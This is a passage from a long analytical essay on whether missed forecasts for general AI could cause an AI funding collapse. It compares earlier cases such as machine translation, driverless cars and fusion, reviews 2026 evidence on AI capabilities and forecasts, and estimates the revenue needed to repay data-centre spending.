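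The calculation leaves out some things that could keep a funder's confidence higher. Experienced funders discount the forecasts they hear. One who hears "five years" but assumes ten will still be 27% confident after ten years, not 12%. A funder may also reasonably grow more confident while the deadline slips if the prototypes clearly improve each year.

### Why useful results keep a doubtful project going

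Suppose reaching the goal is worth $200 million and the work costs $10 million a year. Under the five-year promise, the first year's chance of success is worth about $18 million, so the project is worth funding. After five years without success, another year's chance is worth $9.8 million, slightly less than it costs, so the funder should stop. Continuing will not help, because each further failure lowers the odds.

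Suppose instead that the work also produces useful results each year, such as better software or trained engineers, worth $6 million to the funder whether or not the goal is reachable. The chance of success then has to be worth only $4 million a year, and the funder should pay for eleven years instead of five. If the useful results are worth $10 million a year or more, the funder has no reason to stop, even after giving up on the original goal.

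However, the results have to be useful to the funder. A government may count the benefits to its citizens, but a venture capital fund cannot earn returns for its investors from a method that every company is free to copy. Funders also weigh the results against what else they could buy, as ALPAC did when it compared machine translation with human translators.

### Driverless cars

In 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned that driverless cars could bring on another AI winter. If they proved unsafe in large numbers, or never achieved full autonomy after so many promises, he thought popularity and funding could fall sharply across the whole field. He acknowledged that AI had far more practical uses than in the 1970s, but he saw early signs of disappointment elsewhere. Facebook, for example, had launched M in 2015 as a general-purpose assistant and later reduced it to a small set of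 tasks.

The driverless-car industry missed its targets. Ford said in 2016 that it would offer a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021, but in 2022 it and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint driverless-car company. General Motors had planned to run driverless taxis in several cities in 2019, but it didn't charge passengers for rides until June 2022, and then only in San Francisco. Its subsidiary Cruise lost more than $10 billion in total. Funding for driverless-car companies fell 85%, from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, according to the Beating figures on 虎嗅网, which are in 2025 dollars.

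Driverless cars went through a severe funding winter, but the rest of AI did not. Private investment in all AI companies fell by 28% between 2021 and 2023, according to the AI Index totals that Beating uses, and by 2025 it was well above its earlier peak. Funding for driverless cars also came back, reaching $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

Missed deadlines may not even have caused most of the fall in funding for driverless cars, which was not unusually large for AI at the time. Interest rates rose in 2022 and technology shares dropped, so investors were less willing to fund anything that would take years to pay off. Companies selling AI for office work, an area with fewer famous broken promises, raised $5.1 billion in 2021 and then averaged less than $0.7 billion a year for the next two years, a fall of 86%. Between the peak year and the two years after it, funding also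 fell by 75% for AI in healthcare and by 67% for computer vision.

Marcus's warning is hard to judge from what followed, because chatbots arrived just as money was leaving driverless cars. The companies building the most advanced AI models raised about $1.1 billion in 2022 and $18 billion in 2023. Without that $18 billion, private AI investment in 2023 would have been about 40% below its 2021 level instead of 28%. This estimate is rough because the $18 billion and the investment totals come from different counts, and some of the money might have gone to other AI companies anyway. It suggests that private AI funding would have fallen by less than half even without the chatbot boom, though not by much less.

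The recovery reached few of the companies that had suffered in the slump. From 2016 to 2021, 35 driverless-car companies raised money, and Cruise, the largest recipient, took 23% of it. From 2024 to 2026, 30 companies did, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, took 68%. If the leaders' shares in 2021 and 2026 matched those for the full periods, the other companies raised about $8.5 billion in 2021 and only $6 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Beating compares the first wave to an expensive audition, in which later investors learned whom to back from road tests and accident records.

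New methods also helped bring money back. In July 2026, the Chinese trade-press article *物理AI，让自动驾驶迎来了“第二春”* (钛媒体) credited the driverless-car industry's "second spring" to AI models that predict how the physical world behaves. It reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was entering the field with a team working on such models. Driverless cars had missed their dates, but research elsewhere in AI made the goal look reachable again, so a funder who had treated the missed dates as proof of impossibility would have left too early.

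### Money that moved within AI

Beating's study on 虎嗅网 found the same pattern in other lines of AI. It divides the industry's history into fifteen "narratives", such as expert systems, computer vision and driverless cars, and adds up the funding for each by year. Funding for a narrative fell by more than half in 14 of the 84 year-to-year comparisons the study could make, or one in six. Yet the largest annual fall in total private investment in AI since 2013 was 22%, in 2022. Beating says that investors moved between lines of AI but rarely left the field, with the late 1980s as the one real exception.

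Investors sometimes returned to a field they had left. AI chip companies raised $0.9 billion in 2023 and $15.4 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Funding for companies using AI to discover drugs rose from $0.1 billion in 2022 to $8.9 billion, although one company, Isomorphic Labs, received 55% of the money in that second wave.

These figures have several limits. Beating built its sample of 914 companies from industry rankings, stock exchange lists, collections of failed companies and research reports, so it probably includes most of the prominent companies and misses many small ones. A single very large deal can dominate a year's total. The sums for each narrative cover companies' fundraising but exclude large companies' internal spending on AI and government funding for universities, so a fall in university grants could go unnoticed.

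The data also track companies, not investors. When funding for driverless cars falls and funding for chatbots rises, the same investors may have moved their money, or one group may have left AI while another arrived. The difference matters for predicting the next slump, because investors who have moved once might do it again, while newcomers might be interested only in chatbots.

A string of failures need not drive venture funds out of a field, because they expect most of their bets to fail and hope that a few will pay for the rest. 动察Beating's *谁是中国VC的自己人* (2026) followed 29 leading Chinese venture funds. Of the 391 AI companies they backed between 2014 and 2020, only 3.8% had gone public or been acquired by late 2026. Another 78% had closed or gone at least three years without a recorded funding round. The funds still raised AI's share of their early-stage deals from 4.7% in 2014 to 55%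 in 2025 and 2026.

However, AI's share of investment can rise while the amount invested in it falls. Tng and George (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, found that AI was taking a growing share of Chinese venture investment while overall venture activity remained below its 2021 peak. According to the AI Index, China's share of the world's private AI investment fell from 17.8% in 2021 to 3.6% in 2025. Applied to the world totals, those shares imply that private AI investment in China fell from about $26 billion to $12 billion, which would look like a national winter.

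But the AI Index mainly counts commercial venture capital. The Chinese data company IT Juzi puts Chinese AI funding in 2025 at about 150 billion yuan ($21 billion). According to the study on 虎嗅网, the two counts differ mostly because the AI Index leaves out much of the money that comes from state funds and local industrial funds or that companies raise after listing. 动察Beating found that 31% of the companies backed by leading venture funds later took state money. These companies could turn to the state, which has its own aims, including support for chips and computing power.

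When investors leave one line of AI research, their money can move to another only if the other looks attractive. Investors leaving driverless cars in 2022 could soon turn to chatbots. Specialists leaving expert systems in 1988 had nothing comparable within AI, and customers could buy ordinary databases and workstations instead. If one line of research had grown much larger than all the others, no other line could absorb its funding as fast as it left.

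### Fusion

Nuclear fusion has missed its targets for longer than driverless cars have. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law that aimed for a working demonstration plant around the turn of the century. Neither happened on time. Fusion's budget history is more complicated than the common view that the field keeps its money regardless.

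American spending on magnetic fusion, which uses magnets to confine extremely hot fuel, peaked at about $470 million in 1984. By 1997 it was about $230 million, a fall of roughly two-thirds after inflation. Congress made the sharpest cut, about a third, in the 1996 budget. The Energy Department's fusion budget had risen to about $790 million by 2024, still little more than half the 1984 level after inflation.

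Missed targets cannot fully explain this decline, because most of it came before the deadline in the 1980 law. Oil prices had collapsed in the mid-1980s, so new energy sources seemed less urgent, and Congress was trying to reduce the federal deficit when it made the 1996 cut. The law had also assumed that budgets would rise steeply, which they did not, so fusion researchers missed the target partly because they had lost the money.

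Other fusion projects survived long delays because their funders had made commitments or wanted something other than the missed target. When the members of ITER, a huge experimental reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006, they planned to start operating the reactor in 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034. The members, which include the European Union, China and the United States, kept paying as the estimated cost rose from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. Bakker and Budde found that lasting commitments protect projects, and an international agreement is a good example, although it may also protect a project that deserves to end.

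The National Ignition Facility in California uses lasers to compress tiny capsules of fusion fuel. Its scientists had a 2012 target for getting more energy out of a capsule than the lasers delivered to it, but didn't reach it until December 2022. The facility received hundreds of millions of dollars a year throughout the delay. Its money comes from the American nuclear weapons programme, which uses the facility to study warheads without setting them off. Those studies were worth paying for whether or not a capsule ever ignited, and useful results like these can keep a doubtful project going indefinitely.

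Private investors came later, and by mid-2025 fusion companies had raised nearly $10 billion, by their trade association's count. Many of these investors were willing to fund a goal that governments had failed to reach for half a century, perhaps because better magnets and computers had made success more likely. The long delay had not made fusion unfundable, but the money returned too late for the researchers who lost their jobs in 1996.

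### The cases compared

Projects that missed broadly similar targets had different outcomes. Research generally survived where its results were useful to its funders, or where someone else had a separate reason to fund it. It suffered most where one funder dominated and could get what it wanted more cheaply elsewhere. This comparison can suggest a pattern but not measure its strength, because these are famous cases and judging what counts as useful or as an alternative funder involves some guesswork.

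| Case | Target | Main funder | Useful output | Alternative funders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, United States, 1954–66 | Practical translation within three to five years | Military and other federal agencies | Translations worse and dearer than human ones | Few | Funding dried up, but other AI research kept its money |
| British AI, early 1970s | General AI, with forecast dates still ahead | Science Research Council | Little outside research | Few | Support weakened for almost a decade |
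| Shakey the robot, 1966–72 | A robot that could see and plan | DARPA | Lasting methods for planning and vision | Few | DARPA moved the money to military work |
| Speech understanding, 1971–76 | 1,000 words for the advisers, 10,000 for the programme's founder | DARPA | Working prototypes and statistical methods | Companies such as IBM | DARPA stopped, then returned in 1984 |
| Expert systems, 1980s | Expert skill in software, at a profit | Companies and investors | Large savings for some buyers, high upkeep for most | Federal agencies | The boom collapsed and a smaller market survived |
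| Autonomous land vehicle, 1983–87 | A self-driving military vehicle | DARPA | Research on vision and navigation | Few | DARPA ended the project but funded related work |
| Hydrogen cars, from the late 1990s | Cars on sale by 2004 | Carmakers and governments | Few products | Public energy programmes | Private money became scarce |
| Driverless cars, 2016–26 | Driverless taxis by about 2020 | Investors, carmakers and technology companies | Paid rides in some cities | Wealthy parent companies and new investors | Funding fell by 85%, then recovered, mostly for Waymo |
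| Fusion, since the 1950s | Controlled fusion by 1975, a demonstration plant by about 2000 | Governments | Physics and weapons research | Other governments, later private investors | American magnetic fusion lost two-thirds of its budget and partly recovered, while laser fusion kept its money |

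## Is general AI still out of reach in late 2026?

A missed target can drive investors and agencies away from funding general AI only while it remains out of reach. In early 2025, most AI researchers seemed to think that existing methods would not achieve it. In a survey of 475 people published by the AI association AAAI (2025), 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield general AI. Scaling up means training larger models with more data and computing power.

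Some headlines overstated this result. The Decoder presented it as doubt that language models would achieve general AI, but the question covered all current approaches and asked only whether scaling them up would be enough. Someone who expected general AI by 2028 from language models plus one new idea could still have answered "very unlikely". The result also depends on who answered. According to a summary by van der Weij, 67% of the respondents were academics and only 19% worked in companies, where the strongest models are built and first tested.

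The report gave specific reasons for doubt, saying that AI systems planned poorly over long periods, could not keep learning after training and lacked people's memory for particular events. TechSpot reported that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticised companies' vast investments in scaling. David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia, forecast that 2026 would bring delays to general AI. In January 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that progress could stall.

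### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known evidence on whether progress stalled comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model try each task six times. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

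chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, which is slightly more than threefold in a year. On this measure, progress had sped up since the AAAI survey.

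A 27-hour horizon is less impressive if the work has to be dependable. If we set *β* to 1 for illustration, a model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

The figure of 27 hours is also much less certain than the trend. METR had warned in May that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added longer tasks, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the times people take to complete them are mostly estimates. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous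 blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. But a systematic error in the human times, about as large as the differences between individual people, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

The same multiple of the horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This casts more doubt on some of the early growth in METR's chart than on the growth since March 2025, when the best model's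 horizon was already above 30 minutes.

Even forecasters who followed the measure closely had trouble predicting it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. A new model reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she thought her forecast was much too low. But METR's November figure is close to her January guess. The comparison is rough because the new tasks are harder, but it is a reason not to conclude too much from a single quarter of fast progress.

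### The Riemann hypothesis

METR's tasks are mostly software, but AI has also gone beyond what people had managed in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a conjecture that tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of it he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

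The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The library already contained a statement of the conjecture that specialists had vetted. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written programs accepted the proof.

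The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against the claim that AI cannot do original intellectual work of the highest difficulty. Unlike Deep Blue, Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software and letters. The proof is weaker evidence that AI can do a mathematician's whole job. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the problem and steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

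The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took months of expert guidance. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasted it with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). So AI can produce some new mathematics with almost no help, but the year's most difficult result still needed a specialist. Nobody can yet explain the proof. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and mathematicians expect to spend years extracting the ideas. Explaining a result to other people is also part of intellectual work, and a proof checker can't assess how well that is done.

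### AI that does AI research

Research on AI itself matters more to forecasts than any theorem, because an AI that improves AI could speed up all other progress. The most detailed evidence comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on a model's training but failed at 75% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs a finished model.

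A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a horizon of a little under three hours on OpenAI's real work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Progress on this work was still quick. If success falls with task length as in METR's curve, again with *β* at 1, the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months means the horizon nearly tripled, doubling about every four and a half months. This conversion is rough, since researchers probably hand over different tasks as the agents get better.

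Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary on the assessment titled *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

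That estimate led the AI Futures Project, a prominent group of forecasters, to bring its forecasts forward a long way. The group had already brought some dates forward. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

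Cahn forecast delays, but these forecasters moved their dates earlier during 2026. Their new dates deserve some caution. METR's assessment was the largest single influence on them, so the dates rest heavily on one company and on evidence that is mostly secret. The forecasters also report that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave under a 4% chance to the acceleration they now think has happened. A model that did so poorly at predicting November 2026 is not a very good guide to December 2027. Lifland and colleagues cross-check their dates with simpler methods, which give mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several of these start from the same recent burst of progress and would all be wrong if it faded.

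### The case for a stall

None of these measures had levelled off by November 2026, but there is a serious case that they will, beginning with how recent models learn. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can easily check whether an attempt succeeded, as it can with a proof or a program. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not have sped up in work that is harder to check.

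METR's newer tests support that warning. METR asked models to design tests of AI for its own researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Choosing a research direction is also hard to check, because it may be years before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

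The recent pace may also have come partly from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning that companies cannot repeat. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of companies' computing budgets. If a company starts by spending 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning and multiplies that amount by ten each year, while its total computing power only triples, reinforcement learning will take up the entire total in just under four years. After that, it can grow no faster than the total. If investors also become reluctant to pay for more data centres, the total may grow more slowly too.

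There is also a gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used a broad index of AI ability to estimate the length of METR task that models used inside OpenAI and Google could complete with 80% reliability. These estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. On their own work, both companies' horizons were roughly a quarter of an hour or less. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts would predict.

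Progress could plausibly stall if models master the work that computers can check, the gains don't carry over to judgement, and companies run out of cheap ways to increase training. AI would still write code for researchers, but if progress depends mainly on deciding what to try, faster coding would help less each year.

The weakest assumption in this argument is that models' judgement will not improve. A year before METR's November tests, models were "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. The newest, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, are now "borderline above the bar". This is progress, although METR's staff would not yet use the results. There are too few such tasks to fit a trend with any confidence. METR has also found similar exponential growth in fields other than software, starting from different levels.

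Some of Naam's gap has an innocent explanation too. METR times people who are new to a task, and an employee who knows the project would finish sooner, so an hour on METR's scale represents less work than an hour at OpenAI. Some of the jobs researchers give agents may be impossible for anyone. Naam considers this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less, is ahead. These points probably explain part of the 33-fold difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

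A slowdown in some kinds of work therefore seems quite possible, while a long halt in all of them would need several things to go wrong at once. A slowdown could also be hard to recognise. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale measures improvement in equal units, so the curve on a chart can bend because of the test used. For example, a test that models have nearly mastered will show small gains however fast they are improving. This objection applies less to a complete halt, because checking whether new models are better than old ones only requires ranking them.

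The effects of AI can also lag behind its abilities. In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects would depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its abilities. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, so they are not predicting a stall. But a funder who pays for higher productivity might be disappointed by a decade's results even if the researchers kept all their promises. A hospital, for instance, has to change its procedures, training and insurance before a better diagnostic model saves it any money.

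### Has it already arrived?

The answer depends on what counts as general AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Present systems do not meet this definition, which covers nursing, cooking and building as well as writing code. Even at desk work, OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks, and the company's researchers still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

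Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for general AI instead of a single threshold in their 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*. A "competent" system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The definition leaves out jobs such as nursing and construction, and a reasonable judge might say that the best systems meet it. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding tasks, and they are far above the median mathematician. A stricter judge could cite the philosophical arguments and the useless evaluation designs as evidence that the range is not yet wide enough.

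*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, proposes a third standard, which is to match the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It awards up to ten points for each of ten abilities, such as reasoning, vision and memory. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored under 60 out of 100 and got nothing for storing new long-term memories. Mathematics is worth at most ten points, so a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher on it than one that had mastered what an educated adult knows. Today's models would surely score higher than GPT-5, but a system that starts each job without remembering the last would still not meet the standard.

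General AI, defined here as AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, had not arrived by December 2026. The first premise of the winter argument is that general AI is very hard to achieve or at least far off, but the claim that it is far off has become difficult to defend with any confidence. Even someone who accepts only part of the AI Futures Project's case should take seriously the possibility that general AI will arrive within about ten years, the life of an ordinary venture capital fund.

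Such different standards make it easy to hide a missed target. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title as its November report, that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" on time. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system that finished such tasks only occasionally would meet it. If the definition required finishing most of them, OpenAI's system might not qualify, given what the company reported in November about much shorter tasks. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the same ambiguity could decide whether that goal counts as met.

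People can hide a success in the same way. In 1957 a machine that beat the world chess champion and proved an important theorem would have struck many people as generally intelligent. Machines have now done both, and critics ask for judgement, memory and common sense instead, partly because they have learned that chess needs much less general ability than Simon and Newell thought. But a critic who raises the standard after every success can keep saying that general AI is as remote as ever, and a funder who believes this may stop supporting research that has achieved what researchers promised.

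In 1976, DARPA and the researchers in its speech programme had a written target but no agreed way to test it. A funder who wants to know in 2028 whether OpenAI has built an automated researcher would need to settle now which tasks count, how often the system must succeed, how much help it may have and who will judge the results.

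## Could AI funding collapse now, and would a missed target be the cause?

American government agencies spent $274 million on AI research in 1988, about two-thirds of it through DARPA. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent that much on long-lived assets, mainly data centres and chips, every three hours, or about every eight hours after adjusting for inflation. Most of this capital spending is not research, since the machines also serve paying customers. But AI research now depends on these machines, and the people paying for them could stop for reasons that DARPA's managers never had to consider.

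### Who pays now

The largest payers are technology companies that rent out computing power or use it in their own products. The four companies' cash capital spending was $376 billion in 2025 and $497 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to company filings collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI*. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total will be about $700 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) also counts equipment they acquire through certain leases, and puts their planned spending for the year at $720–740 billion. Some of this spending isn't for AI. The filings don't separate AI from other data centres, and Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter.

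Until recently, the four could easily pay for all this out of their profits. But their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027, about $270 billion more than in 2026. That increase would be more than four times their latest annual free cash flow, so they would need much higher profits or outside funding.

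They have already begun to use other people's money. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, adds Oracle to the group and projects that the five companies' capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. The Bank of England expects the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, much of it commitments to future purchases and leases. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of purchases.

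AI developers borrow too, often with a supplier's help. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are sold, guarantees most of the $30 billion of senior debt. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the senior debt.

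If Anthropic stopped paying while it still owed the full amount, and the chips sold for $14 billion, all of that money would go to the senior lenders. Broadcom would cover the remaining $16 billion they were owed, and the junior lenders would lose everything. A single default could therefore hurt a chip company and several investment funds, even though none of them had promised general AI.

Venture capital firms and other private investors form another group. The start-up funding tracker Crunchbase counted $211 billion for AI companies in 2025, $242 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $102 billion in the third, as AIAIAI.FYI reports. Although funding fell 58% between those two quarters, the third-quarter total was still nearly twice the 2025 quarterly average. AI companies received almost two-thirds of all venture funding that quarter, according to International Business Times' *AI is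 Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The money went to fewer companies, however. Dominguez (2026), in *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3*, reports that the number of venture deals of all kinds fell by 23% while the total reached $698 billion in nine months.

Ordinary shareholders joined them in November, when Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Customers are the last group, and the most important in the long run, because all the others expect to be repaid from what customers spend.

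AI has more funders now than when it relied on DARPA, which should make it safer, but many of them depend on one another. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although nobody outside the two companies has yet paid for any AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others.

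### What one year's spending has to earn

Whether funders stay depends largely on whether the assets pay for themselves. If a company spends *K* on assets that last *n* years and wants an annual return of *r*, it needs an equal payment each year of

*K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)).

At 10% over five years, the payment on $700 billion is $185 billion a year. It must come from the revenue left after electricity, salaries and other running costs. If 60% of revenue is left, the assets must bring in $308 billion a year.

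The result depends heavily on how long the assets last and on the margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. The table shows the annual revenue needed to earn a 10% return on $700 billion of assets, in billions of dollars:

| Asset life | 40% margin | 60% margin | 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 704 | 469 | 352 |
| 5 years | 462 | 308 | 231 |
| 6 years | 402 | 268 | 201 |
| 10 years | 285 | 190 | 142 |

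Five years may be too short an average life for all this spending. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres, with lives of seven to forty years. If the buildings last twenty years on average, the revenue needed at a 60% margin falls to about $222 billion. But a chip that still works may not be worth running if newer ones do the same job with much less electricity. If that happens after three years, the companies will have needed far more revenue than their accounts implied.

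The margin is harder to judge because one customer's payment often has to yield a profit for two businesses. For example, a law firm pays an AI developer, which pays a cloud company for computing power.

Sequoia investor David Cahn reaches a similar result by a rougher method. In *AI’s $1.5T Question* (2026), he doubles the year's data-centre spending of about $750 billion to allow for profit margins. The resulting $1.5 trillion is the revenue those assets must earn over their whole lives, or $300 billion a year over five years. Anomaly Investments' *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So* attributes a larger estimate, $650 billion a year, to J.P. Morgan. That estimate covers the infrastructure being built rather than a single year's purchases. On the five-year, 60% assumptions, it corresponds to roughly two years of spending at the 2026 rate.

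On the same assumptions, the assets the four companies bought in 2025 require about $165 billion of revenue a year, which brings the total for the two years' purchases to $473 billion a year. If the companies kept spending $700 billion a year, after five years they would need about $1.5 trillion of revenue every year.

Reported AI revenue is much lower but growing fast. Anthropic's annual rate had passed $47 billion by May 2026 and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February, according to Epoch AI. Such rates are usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so they exceed actual sales over the past year. In the first quarter, OpenAI took in $5.7 billion and Anthropic about $4.8 billion, according to the newsletter A Letter a Day. Microsoft's AI business had revenue at an annual rate of $37 billion at about that time, according to Scenarica's *The Crossover*. Adding that to the developers'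 revenue would count some money twice, because developers pay cloud companies for computing power.

Cloud sales provide more recent figures. *Alphabet盘后跌超9%*, a Chinese news round-up (罗, 2026), reports that in the third quarter Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103% to $30.7 billion and that of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew by 48% to $33.2 billion. Together, the increases over the previous year come to about $105 billion at an annual rate. AI did not cause all of that growth, but the total excludes Amazon's cloud business and whatever AI adds to advertising sales.

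If AI revenue is roughly $105 billion and doubles annually, as Google Cloud's revenue has just done, it would reach the $473 billion needed for two years' assets in a little over two years. At Azure's growth rate, it would take nearly four years, which is most of a five-year asset's life. So it is not obvious whether the spending is sound. It depends on the fastest recent growth continuing for some time, and the AI industry could be unable to repay its lenders if growth slowed, even to a rate that would be high for most industries.

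### Could anything less than general AI pay for it?

Cahn wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025) that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments then being proposed. If he was right, the whole industry is a bet on general AI, and failure to reach it would ruin its funders. His claim is the strongest recent support for the second premise of the winter argument, that funders pay because they expect general AI.

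He was writing about proposals for data centres that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts, much more than companies can build in a year. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost at about $41 billion per gigawatt, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. At that price, 100 gigawatts would cost $4.1 trillion and 250 about $10 trillion. If the computing equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts twenty, the smaller plan would need about $1.5 trillion a year in revenue to earn a 10% return at a 60% margin, and the larger would need about $3.7 trillion.

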